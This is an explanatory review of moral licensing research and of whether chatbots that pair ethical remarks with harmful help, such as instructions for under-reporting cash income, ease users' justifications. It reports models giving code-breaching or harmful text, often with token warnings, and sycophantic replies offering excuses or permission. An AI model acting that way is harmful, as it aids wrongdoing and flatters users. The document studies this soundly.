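# Moral licensing and AI advice: can a system's ethical language help users justify harmful requests?

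## What moral licensing is and what the question about AI advice asks

Moral licensing is the proposed tendency of people who have just done something good to allow themselves something worse. For example, someone who gave to charity in the morning might feel freer to cheat at cards in the evening. Psychologists have run well over a hundred experiments on the idea, though the effect has replicated poorly. A similar question arises about AI chatbots, which can combine ethical remarks with help on a dubious task in a single reply. Suppose a house painter who receives part of her pay in cash asks a chatbot to help her declare less of it to the tax office. The reply includes remarks about fairness to other taxpayers and the value of honesty, followed by instructions. The question is whether those remarks make the under-reporting easier for her to justify than the instructions alone would.

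### Four possible replies

The chatbot could have answered her in four ways, which differ in whether they include ethical framing and whether they include detailed help. Ethical framing is the moral language in a reply: warnings, talk of values, or reasons why the act may be acceptable. Detailed help is the part of a reply that makes the task easier to carry out.

| Reply | What the painter reads |
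|---|---|
| Refusal | The chatbot declines and leaves it there |
| Refusal with ethical framing | The chatbot declines and adds that hidden income shifts the burden onto other taxpayers |
| Plain help | An explanation of how to under-report the cash |
| Paired response | Remarks on fairness and honesty, then the same explanation |

Models do produce paired responses, which combine ethical remarks with instructions. The question is whether these responses affect users differently from the same instructions given alone. Comparing them with refusals would confuse the effect of the remarks with the effect of the instructions. If painters who received the paired response hid more income than painters whom the chatbot refused to help, the instructions might account for the whole difference. When both groups receive the same instructions, only the ethical framing can explain any remaining difference.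 The remarks on honesty might ease a painter's conscience or trouble it, or they might have no effect because she skips to the instructions. Their content may also matter, since a warning and an excuse are both ethical framing but would probably have opposite effects.

Existing methods of scoring replies do not always separate how much a reply helps from whether it acknowledges the harm. The scale in *Measuring Moral LLM Responses in Multilingual Capacities* (2025) has one grade for replies that give detailed instructions without acknowledging the harm, and another for replies that acknowledge the harm and give some information, but too little for anyone to complete the act. The reply the painter got fits neither grade, because it gave full instructions and fully acknowledged the harm.

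Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing paired responses with plain help and measuring what users then think or do. The evidence has to come from related research, beginning with the experiments from which licensing got its name.

### Monin and Miller's three studies

In 2001, the social psychologists Benoît Monin and Dale Miller published three studies of licensing, all about prejudice, which most of their participants would have been anxious not to show. *Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010), a review of the first decade of work on licensing, explains that a person who has already shown she is unprejudiced can voice a preference that might seem prejudiced without worrying how it looks.

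Participants in the first study had the chance to disagree with blatantly sexist statements. They then judged whether a man or a woman would be better suited to a stereotypically masculine job. They favored a man more strongly than a comparison group that wasn't given such statements did.

In the second study, participants made a choice instead of responding to statements. They played an employer filling a consulting post from five applicants. For some participants, the best-qualified applicant was African-American and the other four were White, while a comparison group saw five White applicants. Nearly everyone in the first group picked the African-American applicant. All participants then imagined being the police chief of a small town, with a mostly White force whose officers had negative attitudes towards Black people and where a Black officer had recently resigned over the hostile conditions.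 They judged whether a vacancy for a deputy would suit a Black person, a White person, or both equally. Participants who had chosen the African-American applicant were more inclined than the comparison group to say that the job suited a White person. The pattern was the same when the outstanding applicant was a woman and the second job was a masculine one.

Nearly everyone offered the chance to make the unprejudiced choice took it, so the two groups differed in the choice they were randomly given but hardly at all in character. A simple survey could not have produced such similar groups, because people who choose to do good deeds probably differ in many other ways from people who do not.

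In the third study, some participants again established their lack of prejudice, while others had no chance to. Participants then expressed the same kind of questionable preference, this time to an audience that knew nothing about their earlier behaviour. Those who had established their lack of prejudice were still more willing to say what they preferred.

These studies measured an opinion that an unprejudiced person could also hold, out of concern for a Black recruit's welfare. Later researchers measured dishonest behavior. In an experiment by Nina Mazar and Chen-Bo Zhong, which Merritt and colleagues describe, participants who had shopped from a mostly "green" range of products were more likely than those who had shopped from a conventional range to lie for money and to take more cash than they had won.

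### Credits and credentials

Merritt and colleagues distinguish two explanations of how a good deed could free someone to do a bad one.

In the moral credits model, conscience works like a bank account. Good deeds add to the balance. When tempted, a person clearly sees that giving in would be wrong but feels that her balance covers it. Giving in makes her feel somewhat worse about herself and lowers the balance, so a run of bad deeds would eventually use up the licence.

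On the moral credentials account, a good deed gives a person evidence of what she is like. She uses this evidence to interpret later acts that have both a shameful and a respectable explanation. For example, she might dismiss a Black employee either because she is racist or because the employee is incompetent. Her earlier deed counts against the shameful explanation, so she settles on the respectable one. The act then no longer looks wrong to her and does not damage her self-image. Her evidence is not used up, so she can go on acting in the same way as long as each new act can be explained respectably.

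Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the credentials account easier to see. The numbers here are invented. Let an ambiguous act, such as preferring a White deputy in the police story, have probability 0.6 if the person is prejudiced and 0.4 if she is not. Suppose she starts out thinking that there is a 0.3 chance that she is prejudiced. After the act, the chance is

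0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.18 / 0.46 ≈ 0.39.

Now let a good deed come first and bring her starting figure down to 0.1. The same act then gives

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.06 / 0.42 ≈ 0.14.

The dubious act counts against her in both cases. But with the credential she ends up at 0.14, so she sees herself more favorably after the act than she would have seen herself before it if she had no credential.

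A good record barely helps when an act is so blatant that it has only one likely explanation. Suppose a prejudiced person makes an openly racist remark with probability 0.2 and an unprejudiced person does so with probability 0.002. The same calculation then gives a probability of about 0.98 that the speaker is prejudiced without the credential, and about 0.92 with it.

For a good deed to move the figure from 0.3 to 0.1, an unprejudiced person must be nearly four times as likely to do it as a prejudiced one. In the original experiments, nearly everyone picked the best-qualified of five applicants, so that choice is much weaker evidence. If it worked as a credential, participants gave it far more weight than it deserved, perhaps because the conclusion suited them.

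A good deed can therefore excuse a blatant wrong on the credits account, but only an ambiguous one on the credentials account. Daniel Effron, who co-wrote the 2010 review, said of credits in Nautilus' *Why Doing Good Makes It Easier to Be Bad* that the bad deeds "don't have to be rationalizable". Merritt and colleagues propose two tests to distinguish the accounts. One is to ask people how bad the act is. Someone drawing on credits should think it as bad as anybody else does, while someone with a credential should think it less bad. The other is to see whether the licence runs out.

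Effron and Monin (2010), in *Letting people off the hook*, studied the same distinction in people judging someone else's conduct. These observers excused sexual harassment by someone with a record of fighting adolescent drug use, but not by someone with a record of fighting sexual harassment, because that person looked like a hypocrite. When it was unclear whether the behaviour amounted to harassment, either record helped, but only the one in the same area changed what observers took the behaviour to be. With a record in another area, they forgave the behaviour without seeing it differently. These results roughly fit Merritt and colleagues' view that both accounts are true and apply in different situations. However, they concern how people judge others, and people may be more or less generous about their own conduct.

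Other evidence does not support the common assumption that people license themselves mainly in grey areas. In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, a meta-analysis of 115 experiments, coders rated how ambiguous each experiment's final act was. An effect size (d or g) is the difference between two groups' averages, expressed in standard deviations, a measure of spread. An effect of 0.2, which psychologists call small, puts the average member of one group at about the 58th percentile of the other. The average effect was 0.27 where the act was highly ambiguous and 0.18 where it had little or no ambiguity, a difference that could easily be due to chance. However, the coders may have seen the acts differently from the participants, and the result would also make sense if licensing worked through credits for blatant acts and through credentials for ambiguous ones.

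The painter's case looks blatant, because she knows she owes tax on the cash and evidence of her good character does not change that. Moral credits could still excuse her. Moral credentials could do so only if something first made it less clear that the act was wrong. A chatbot's reply might do that, for example by saying that the tax system treats small traders harshly.

### Who has to be convinced

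Neither account specifies who must be convinced that the person is decent. It could be the person herself, if her motive is self-image, or other people, if her motive is reputation, in which case their good opinion of her makes them somewhat more lenient with her afterward.

Monin and Miller's third study supports the self-image explanation, because the audience could not have known about the licence. An experiment by Uzma Khan and Ravi Dhar supports it too. Participants who imagined doing something altruistic, such as volunteering for a charity, then rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, and this higher opinion statistically accounted for their greater readiness to choose a luxury over a necessity. Merritt and colleagues concluded that licensing is more than a way of managing appearances, but cautioned that a person who is alone may still be imagining what others would say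 if they knew.

The later meta-analysis, *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, suggests that licensing has to do with reputation. The average effect was 0.65 when participants knew someone would see their responses and 0.13 when nobody was watching. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results lowered these figures to 0.51 and about zero. The estimate for observed participants rests on only 11 effects and 546 people, and after the correction its margin of error extends to zero. Experiments with and without an audience also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show that the audience caused the difference. Still, the difference is large, and a rougher version of it appears between in-person experiments, where licensing showed up, and online experiments, where on average it did not.

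The painter is typing alone. If licensing depends on reputation, it is unlikely to occur in a private exchange with a chatbot, unless users care what the chatbot thinks of them. It could still occur there if it depends on self-image.

### Consistency, disengagement and justification

A good deed can also lead to more good deeds, a pattern known as moral consistency. In the classic "foot-in-the-door" experiments, people who had agreed to a small request for help were more likely to agree to a larger one. In another study from the 1970s, fifth graders whom adults repeatedly described as tidy dropped less litter than those told to be tidy. Merritt and colleagues suggest that such a label makes a child feel committed to tidiness, and that this commitment leads to consistency, while a sense of having already done enough leads to licensing.

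Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, reviewed the research on when a good deed leads to consistent behaviour and when it leads to licensing. They found that people tend towards consistency when they think in the abstract about how the deed reflects their values, and towards licensing when they think concretely about what it achieved. Licensing does not extend to acts that plainly threaten an identity the person cherishes. The evidence for this account is thin, since hardly any single study has found significant consistency under one condition and significant licensing under another.

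Mullen and Monin also point out that many studies had no neutral baseline. For example, in a study by Jordan, Mullen and Murnighan, people who recalled doing something moral cheated more on a mathematics task than people who recalled doing something immoral. The moral memory may have licensed cheating, or the immoral memory may have made people want to make up for what they had done, in which case the study found no licensing. Only a third group, with a neutral memory, could distinguish these explanations. In the AI case, plain help without ethical language serves as that neutral condition.

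A chatbot's ethical language might well lead users to behave consistently. A reply telling the painter that she evidently cares about honesty resembles the label adults gave the tidy fifth graders, and Mullen and Monin associate talk of values with consistent behavior. There is no good reason to assume in advance that ethical framing does harm.

Moral disengagement, a term from the psychologist Albert Bandura, is a much broader concept than licensing. *Selective Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, 2002) argues that people ordinarily keep to their standards because they expect to condemn themselves if they don't. They disengage when they switch off that self-condemnation for a particular act. They can present the act as serving a worthy cause, give it a harmless name, compare it with something worse, play down the damage, or blame the victim. They can also put the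 responsibility on someone else. Bandura cites Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants delivered increasingly harsh punishments after the experimenter ordered them to and accepted full responsibility for the consequences.

Moral disengagement doesn't require a good deed. The painter can tell herself that she is only keeping what an unfair system would take from her, without appealing to her record as a citizen. When a chatbot's ethical framing consists of reasons why the act may be acceptable, moral disengagement describes its possible effect better than licensing does.

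A self-serving justification, which lies between the two, is a reason that a person accepts because it permits what she already wants to do. *Self-Serving Justifications* (Shalvi, Gino and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes reasons that people find before doing wrong, which make the act look excusable, from efforts to make up for it afterwards, such as confessing or doing a good deed. In its example, which closely resembles the painter's, a man on a business trip to his home town takes his father to an expensive restaurant and wonders whether to claim the bill as a travel expense. He reasons that the rules are unclear and that his father always gives good business advice.

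A simple experiment shows how little material people need for such reasoning. Participants rolled a die in private and reported the number, knowing that a higher number earned more money. Only the first roll counted for pay, but participants who rolled three times reported higher first rolls than those who rolled once. Shalvi and colleagues explain that the extra rolls gave people a high number they had really seen, and reporting it as the first roll felt less like a lie than making a number up. A chatbot's half-relevant remark about the tax code might help the painter in the same way.

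Shalvi and colleagues count licensing as one kind of justification before the act, along with ambiguity and the thought that somebody else will benefit. The terms therefore overlap, but the painter's words would usually show which one fits. If she says she is owed this after all her unpaid work for the neighbours, she is licensing herself. If she says that cash from friends is hardly income, she is using ambiguity in the rules as a self-serving justification. If she says "The chatbot told me how", she is displacing responsibility, which is a form of disengagement.

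### Why the AI case is at most an analogue

In self-licensing, the same person does the good deed and the bad deed and judges both. *Moral Observer-Licensing in Cyberspace* distinguishes this from observer-licensing, in which someone excuses another person's misconduct because of that person's good record. The painter's exchange fits neither definition, because the chatbot supplies the ethical language, while the painter hides the income and has to feel all right about doing so. She has done nothing good herself, unless asking the chatbot counts as a good deed.

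Several of the older experiments included a check that bears directly on this, because their designers wanted to rule out the possibility that moral words or images had produced the effect by themselves. Merritt and colleagues report three such checks:

- Sonya Sachdeva and colleagues had people write a short story using either flattering or unflattering moral words, about themselves or about someone they knew. Those who wrote flatteringly about themselves gave the least to charity afterwards. When the story was about someone else, the choice of words made no difference.
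- In Mazar and Zhong's shopping experiment, people who only looked at the green products, without choosing any, did not show the effect.
- In a study from around the 2008 US election, supporters of Barack Obama who had the chance to endorse him were then readier to say that the police job suited a White person. Supporters who merely identified him as the younger of two candidates were not.

If these results are sound, reading a chatbot's remarks about honesty should not license anything unless the person contributes something of her own. The results are limited evidence, since each comes from a single experiment in a literature with a poor record of replication, but they all count against the idea that ethical words act as a licence by themselves.

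However, people may need to do very little to gain a licence. Khan and Dhar paid participants two dollars and found that those who had merely imagined agreeing to help a fellow student gave less of it to charity. In a study by Robin Tanner and Kurt Carlson, people who first said how likely they would be to give blood in an ideal world then gave much lower estimates for the real one. If an imagined favour or a stated ideal is enough, the painter might also gain a licence by writing that she wants to be fair to everybody, or by asking whether her plan is wrong. People also seem to gather licences in advance. Merritt and colleagues report that participants who expected to have to choose between a better-qualified White applicant and a Black one were quicker to describe other people's ambiguous behaviour as racist. A user could ask a chatbot an ethical question for the same reason.

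Disclaimers are the closest thing in this literature to ethical framing. Alexander Czopp had Black and White participants judge a White man who made a potentially offensive claim about African-Americans, with or without the preface "I'm not racist or anything, but". With the preface, White participants thought him marginally less racist and Black participants thought him significantly more so. Moral language that takes no effort can therefore backfire with the people who might be hurt. The painter wouldn't be hurt by her own tax return, and she has every reason to be easily persuaded by such language.

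Strictly speaking, then, the effect of a paired response on the painter is not moral licensing as Monin and Miller studied it, but it might have a similar result in four ways. First, she might feel licensed because she treats the system's show of conscience as partly her own, as people may do with the good deeds of their group (vicarious licensing), or simply because she consulted it. Second, the system's approval might make her surer that she is right, especially if the model is sycophantic, meaning that it tends to agree with users or approve of them more than the facts warrant. Third, the reply might give her reasons she would not have found herself, although *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) suggests that advice can sway people even when it comes without reasons. Fourth, she might shift responsibility onto the system. *Moral AI and the Erosion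 of Its Own Demand* (2026) traces this danger to work by Köbis and colleagues on AI as a partner or delegate that lets people profit from unethical conduct while keeping their distance from it.

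## How well the human licensing effect has held up

Early estimates suggested that good deeds have a modest licensing effect on the people who do them. The estimates shrank as researchers corrected for missing studies and repeated the original experiments with more participants. It is now doubtful that the average effect differs from zero when nobody is watching.

### The early average and the missing studies

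*A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing* (Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg, 2015) pooled 91 comparisons between people who had done a good deed and a control group. Its opening example is close to the painter's case: someone volunteers at a community center and later "forgets" to report some income on a tax return. The average effect was 0.31 standard deviations, which puts the average person who had done a good deed at about the 62nd percentile of the control group for bad behavior. Published studies showed larger effects than unpublished ones, an early sign that publication bias may have inflated the average.

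The 91 studies had 7,397 participants in total, or about 81 each. With 40 people in each of two groups, the difference between them has to reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, the usual standard for ruling out chance. If journals accepted only significant results in the expected direction, every published study of that size would report an effect of at least 0.44, even if the true effect were zero. This distortion is called publication bias. It can inflate the results of large studies much less, because with 1,500 people in each group a difference of 0.07 is enough. Researchers can add to the distortion by stopping data collection as soon as a result becomes significant, or by reporting only the outcome that showed the effect.

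In *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, Kuper and Bott (2019) tried to remove the effect of that bias. They started from a later and larger meta-analysis by Simbrunner and Schlegelmilch, which had found an average effect of 0.32, and found errors in it. For example, it had recorded one experiment's effect of about 0.5 as two effects above 3, because the original article had labeled standard errors as standard deviations. After Kuper and Bott fixed such errors and merged overlapping results, 76 effects remained, with an average of 0.27. They then applied two corrections for publication bias.

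One correction, PET-PEESE, relies on the link between a study's size and its result. Kuper and Bott plotted each effect against its standard error, a measure of imprecision that shrinks as a study gets larger, and fitted a straight line. Without publication bias, small and large studies should usually scatter around the same average and the line should be flat. The line for licensing slopes steeply:

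expected effect = −0.05 + 1.36 × standard error.

A study with 40 people per group has a standard error of about 0.22, which corresponds to an effect of 0.25 on the line. An infinitely large study would have a standard error of zero, which corresponds to an effect of −0.05. This is the corrected estimate, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.26 to 0.16.

The other correction, the three-parameter selection model, uses whether each result was significant. It assumes that nonsignificant results are less likely to reach the meta-analyst, and estimates how much less likely, along with the average true effect and how much true effects vary. If there are fewer nonsignificant results than expected, the model adjusts for the missing ones, which lowers the average. This method gave an average effect of 0.18, with an interval from 0.06 to 0.29.

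The gap between −0.05 and 0.18 could partly be chance, since any value from 0.06 to 0.16 fits both intervals. Each method can also give a wrong estimate. PET-PEESE treats every link between small samples and large effects as bias. If researchers recruited fewer people because they knew in advance that an effect was large, the method would overcorrect. Kuper and Bott doubt that this happened. Nobody knew what made licensing stronger or weaker, and when researchers repeated the same small experiments with more people, the effects shrank.

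The selection model depends on the cut-off that researchers and journals used to decide whether a result counted as a success. Kuper and Bott first set it at the conventional 5% level. However, some licensing papers had treated "marginally significant" results as support or used a more lenient one-sided test. When Kuper and Bott loosened the cut-off to account for this, the estimate fell to about 0.05 or lower. They tried this only after seeing that the two methods disagreed, so the result is suggestive at best. Many experiments also measured several outcomes, which meta-analysts average. If a paper was published because one outcome was significant, the average hides that selection. In Kuper and Bott's simulations, this made the model overestimate the effect, by more than 0.10 in the most extreme case.

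So there are better reasons to think 0.18 is too high than to think −0.05 is much too low. Research on ego depletion, the idea that self-control runs down with use, also provides a precedent. A meta-analysis of almost 200 studies estimated that effect at 0.62. A reanalysis using PET-PEESE reduced the estimate to roughly zero, and two large replication projects then found no effect.

### Harmful acts and missed good deeds

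Another weakness of the early meta-analyses was that they included only experiments whose designers had predicted licensing, and left out similar experiments whose designers had predicted consistency. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) included both kinds, for a total of 217 effects from 31,242 people. The average effect was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero.

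That average combines opposite results. Foot-in-the-door experiments averaged −0.44, a clear consistency effect. The other experiments averaged 0.03 when researchers went on to measure a good act, such as giving to charity, and 0.25 when they measured a harmful one, such as cheating. After a good deed, people were apparently no less generous than anyone else, but they behaved somewhat worse when they had a chance to do wrong.

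Harmful acts are the relevant ones for AI advice, since the painter is thinking of filing a false tax return rather than giving less to charity. The estimated effect for harmful acts is 0.25, but correcting for publication bias brings it close to zero, to −0.04 with PET-PEESE and 0.004 with the selection model. Ferguson and colleagues warn against treating either figure as the true effect, because both methods can give wrong estimates. They conclude that studies are probably missing and that the true effect is smaller than 0.25.

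Ferguson and colleagues also tested the moral credits and moral credentials accounts, and found little support for either. Both imply that people should find it hard to excuse a blatant wrong in the same area as their good deed, because it would look hypocritical. When the team counted every harmful act as blatant, they still found an average effect of 0.25 in such cases. However, some of the acts had an innocent explanation, like the choice of a White deputy in Monin and Miller's police story. Without those acts, the average was near zero, but it came from only five effects, too few to settle the question.

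Ferguson and colleagues mention a different explanation, from van de Ven and colleagues, which they call speculative. On this view, cheating usually brings a gain, so people tempted to cheat look for an excuse, and a recent good deed is a convenient one. If so, the good deed matters only because it is available, and a chatbot's remark might work just as well. Experimenters could test this by varying how much people stand to gain, since a larger temptation should produce more licensing.

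### Repeating the original experiments

Statistical corrections for publication bias rely on guesses about unpublished studies. Researchers can avoid this problem by repeating an experiment and reporting the result whatever it is, and several teams have done this with the best-known licensing experiments.

Sachdeva and colleagues' experiments, in which people wrote stories about themselves using flattering words, had only 14 to 17 people per group and showed effect sizes of about 0.6. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014), Blanken and three colleagues repeated the experiments with 105 and then 150 Dutch students in the laboratory, and with 940 Americans online. None of these attempts showed licensing. The average effect size across the original experiments and the replications was 0.07, with an interval from −0.20 to 0.35. Around half of the participants in the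 replications ignored the instructions, for instance by writing about somebody else or denying that the flattering words applied to them, but the results still showed no licensing when those participants were excluded.

Urban, Bahník and Kohlová repeated Mazar and Zhong's green-shopping experiment three times, with 1,274 people in all according to Kuper and Bott, and also found no licensing. These failures matter for the question about AI because two of the checks suggesting that moral words or images do not license by themselves came from Sachdeva's and Mazar and Zhong's experiments. If the main effects in those experiments were flukes, we can learn very little from the absence of an effect in the checks.

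Attempts to replicate Monin and Miller's studies have had mixed results. Many Labs 3, a project in which many laboratories ran the same set of experiments, repeated their sexist-statements study with more than 3,000 people. The effect was 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. The sample was large enough that the margin of error is about 0.07 either way, which makes this the best single piece of evidence that licensing exists.

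Many Labs 3 tried to replicate a different result, an interaction in which the effect of credentials differed between men and women. The interaction did not reappear. In *Be careful what you wish for* (2016), Monin objected that the original theory had predicted only an overall effect of credentials, and that he and Miller had found the interaction unexpectedly in their data. This is a fair defense of the theory, although the overall effect was still about a sixth of its original size.

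*Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the study in which participants first hire a consultant and then judge who would suit a second job. It was a registered report, meaning that reviewers approved the plan before the team collected any data. The final sample was 932 Americans recruited online. The effect for ethnicity was between 0.02 and 0.08, which is practically nothing. The effect for gender was between −0.38 and −0.50, so participants who had been able to pick an outstanding woman were then less inclined to favor a man.

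Each result is a range because Xiao and colleagues ran the analysis both with and without participants who preferred a Black or female candidate for the second job. The original analysis included these participants, but Xiao and colleagues argue in their *Reply to PCIRR decision letter #185* that licensing theory gives no reason to regard such a preference as more moral than a neutral answer. Including or excluding them made little difference. Chambers (2024) calls the outcome a "resounding non-replication" in the paper's editorial recommendation, *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*.

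One of the reviewers, Štěpán Bahník, suggested that choosing a Black or female applicant may no longer make participants feel virtuous. Twenty years ago, they may have felt that they were choosing the best applicant despite her race or sex, but now they may feel that they are choosing her because of it. In the new study, more people picked the outstanding applicant when that person was Black or female than when he was a White man, which fits the suggestion. If Bahník is right, the experiment gave nobody a credential and so did not test licensing. This explanation works less well for Sachdeva's experiments, which failed to replicate within five years.

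### An audit of randomly chosen studies

Replicators tend to pick famous studies, which may be unusually strong or weak. An audit avoids this problem by choosing studies at random. Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues presented an audit titled *Moral Licensing* in 2024 but do not appear to have published it in a journal since.

The team began with 224 articles and found about 110 experiments, from 53 papers, that they could run online. They drew papers at random and assigned each to one of 22 students in a doctoral seminar. Another student checked the survey and the analysis. The team registered their plans in advance, stayed as close as possible to the original materials and recruited two and a half times as many participants as the original experiments had. When the original researchers had predicted licensing under one condition but not another, the team counted two findings, for a total of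 25.

| Result | Original studies | Replications |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | 73% | 8% |
| Consistency | 4% | 20% |
| No significant effect | 24% | 72% |

The 8% represents two of the 25 findings, one of them only marginally significant. Even if none of the 25 effects were real, roughly one test in 20 would give a significant result by chance, and about half of those results would point towards licensing, so chance could explain the one clear success. The five consistency results are harder to attribute to chance, although two come from the same paper. All five concerned good acts, either protecting the environment or giving to charity.

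Both licensing results concerned harmful acts, as one would expect from Ferguson and colleagues' analysis. In the clear one, by Berger and colleagues, people who earned money through a platform with a social purpose then reported less of their taxable income. This is the closest result in this literature to the painter's case, but it would be a mistake to rely heavily on it, because anyone who searches 25 findings for one that resembles their own question has a fair chance of finding one.

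Donnelly and colleagues also calculated the original studies' statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. Median power was 59% for the effects the original studies reported, but only 11% for the effects found on replication. If the replication effects are closer to the truth, about one in nine of the original studies should have detected an effect. Nearly three-quarters did, and selective reporting is the obvious explanation. Of the 25 replications, 64% pointed in the same direction as the original. This might reflect small true effects, but with no true effects, chance would produce at least that much agreement about one time in nine.

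The audit has one important limitation. It could include only experiments that work online, and some researchers think that licensing needs an audience.

### Whether licensing needs an audience

In *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, Amanda Rotella and three colleagues argue that keeping a good reputation takes less effort than earning one, so a person can behave slightly worse in front of people who already think well of her without losing their good opinion. A person alone at a computer has no such audience. Psychology moved many of its experiments online during the same years that licensing stopped replicating, so an effect that depends on an audience could be real and still seem to vanish.

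To test this, they collected 155 effects from 115 experiments with 21,770 participants. Two coders rated how closely other people observed the participants in each experiment. They counted participants as unobserved if they were alone in a room or online, and as partly observed if they were in a shared laboratory or classroom. Participants were explicitly observed if they answered the experimenter directly or knew that someone would see their responses. The coders agreed almost perfectly, but about a quarter of the effects came from experiments described too vaguely to rate.

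The first four columns of figures below come from Rotella and colleagues. The last column is a rough estimate of the effect one would expect from sample size alone, calculated by putting each row's average sample size into Kuper and Bott's line.

| Observation | Number of effects | People per effect | Average effect | After bias correction | Expected from study size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 219 | 0.13 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
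| Partial | 38 | 83 | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Explicit | 11 | 50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.33 |

To correct for publication bias, Rotella and colleagues averaged the results of 36 statistical models, giving more weight to models that fitted the data better. Some models used a form of PET-PEESE, some used a selection model, and some made no correction. They therefore did not have to choose between PET-PEESE and selection models, the two methods that had given Kuper and Bott such different answers.

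The Bayes factor for licensing under explicit observation was 9.14, meaning the data are 9.14 times more probable if there is an effect than if there is none. A reader who began with even odds would now give the effect a 90% chance of being real, and a skeptic who began at 20% would move to about 70%. The factor depends on what size of effect the analyst considers plausible beforehand. Under six alternative assumptions, it ranged from 0.73, which slightly favors no effect, to 18.88.

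The paper reports a Bayes factor of 0.11 for unobserved participants, which means the data are about nine times more probable if there is no effect. Elsewhere it gives 0.36, which would make them slightly less than three times more probable. The 26% probability of an effect printed beside the 0.11 matches 0.36, so the evidence against private licensing is probably weaker than the abstract suggests.

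The explicitly observed experiments were much smaller than the others, and small experiments tend to overestimate effects. Judging by the last column, sample size could account for all of the average effect in the unobserved and partly observed experiments, and for about half of it in the explicitly observed ones. This calculation is crude because it uses average sample sizes and a line fitted to an earlier set of studies, many of which are probably also in this set. It leaves an effect of about 0.3 in the explicitly observed experiments, which could be due to the audience or to anything else those 11 experiments had in common.

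Published experiments had an average effect of 0.26, compared with 0.02 for unpublished ones. Rotella and colleagues controlled for publication and for whether the experiment took place online, and explicit observation still predicted larger effects. However, they did not test whether the year of an experiment mattered, and they did not rate the experiments' quality. They also could not rule out that experimenters who collect answers face to face reveal which answer they hope for.

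Other evidence does little to support the reputation account. Two of the three failed attempts to repeat Sachdeva's experiments were run in a laboratory under nearly the same conditions as the originals, so a move online cannot explain them. The account also implies that licensing should depend on the same people witnessing both the good deed and the later act, because someone who did not see the good deed has no reason to be lenient. Yet Ferguson and colleagues found no reliable difference in licensing between experiments with one apparent audience and experiments that presented the two tasks as unrelated. This comparison is weak because it counts an experiment as having one audience whenever the researchers did not try to suggest two. Individual experiments also conflict. Kristofferson and colleagues found licensing only when both acts were public, while Greene and Low found it only when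 the later act was private.

Licensing in front of an audience remains plausible, but nobody has established it. Doing so would take a large experiment that randomly assigns people to be watched or not and keeps the same observer throughout.

### What size of effect to assume

The relevant estimates of the licensing effect for a person alone with a chatbot are 0.13 before correction and about zero after it, unless she feels that the chatbot is watching. For harmful acts, with or without an audience, the estimates are 0.25 before correction and about zero after it. In the one large replication that found licensing, the effect was 0.15.

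A sensible working range is therefore zero to about 0.15, and a true figure of zero would not be surprising. If 30% of people in the painter's position would hide income anyway, an effect of 0.15 would raise that share to about 35%. This increase would matter across millions of users, but no one would notice it in an individual conversation. The figure of 0.31 from the first meta-analysis, which people still quote, is too high for this purpose, and 0.51 applies at most to people who know that someone will see what they do.

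The effect can vary between settings even if its average is near zero. Rotella and colleagues estimated that true effects in experiments with unobserved participants vary with a standard deviation of about 0.17. If those effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, about one setting in six would have a licensing effect larger than 0.17 and another one in six would have a consistency effect that large, though nobody can yet predict which settings.

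All these figures describe people who did, remembered or imagined a good deed of their own. Kuper and Bott left out experiments on vicarious licensing, as did Rotella and colleagues, so their averages do not cover cases where the license comes from another person's good deed, let alone from a machine.

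## How often models combine ethical language with harmful help

Models add ethical language to only some of the harmful help they give, and the rate varies widely by model and request. Most studies count all such language as a "warning", although it takes several forms that might affect readers differently.

### Five kinds of ethical framing

A chatbot that explains to the house painter how to under-report her cash could add any of these remarks:

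| Kind of framing | What the painter might read |
|---|---|
| Warning against the act | "Hiding income is tax evasion, and other taxpayers have to make up the difference." |
| Legal or professional disclaimer | "I'm not a tax adviser, so don't treat this as legal advice." |
| Statement of the model's values | "Honesty matters a great deal to me." |
| Appeal to the user's good intentions | "You obviously want to do right by everyone." |
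| Reason why the act may be acceptable | "The rules are very hard on small traders." |

Only the warning gives her a reason to stop. The disclaimer is about the chatbot's qualifications, not whether she should hide the money. A statement of values could matter if a machine's show of conscience can make people feel licensed to do wrong. The appeal to her good intentions might make her more honest, much as calling the fifth graders tidy made them tidier, but it might also reassure her that someone like her can't be doing much wrong. The last remark offers her a self-serving justification. A sycophantic model would probably favor the last two kinds.

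A sentence can belong to more than one kind. *When LLM Therapists Become Salespeople* (Kong and Moon, 2025) quotes a model's reply about using a counseling technique to sell phones. The model approved of the idea "as long as the approach remains ethical", which is both a caution and a permission.

Replies also differ in how close they come to giving permission. *Recognition Without Authorization* (Van Nuenen, 2026) sorts relationship advice into four levels: explicit permission ("you can leave"), conditional permission ("if he doesn't change, consider leaving"), affirmation of values ("you deserve better") and sympathy ("that sounds really hard"). In the painter's case, "You can leave the small jobs off" would be explicit permission. "You deserve a fairer tax system" would be an affirmation, but she might still treat it as permission.

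### How often harmful help comes with a warning

The best count of responses that pair ethical language with harmful help comes from a test of professional ethics. In *TenetBench*, Anichkov, Vinogradov and colleagues (2026) took clauses from Russian-language codes of conduct and generated requests for text that would breach them. For example, a procurement officer might ask for a justification of a choice of supplier when the code forbids that justification. Fourteen models each answered 279 requests. Another model judged whether each reply contained text that breached the clause and whether it included a refusal or warning. These judgments agreed closely with human specialists' verdicts.

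Of the 3,906 replies, 2,622 (67%) contained text that breached the code. Most of these, 2,215, had neither a warning nor a refusal. The other 407 (10% of all replies and 16% of the harmful ones) were paired responses, which combined harmful text with a warning, a refusal or both. Of the 551 replies that contained a warning but no refusal, 400 still contained harmful text, so a warning was a poor sign that the model had withheld it.

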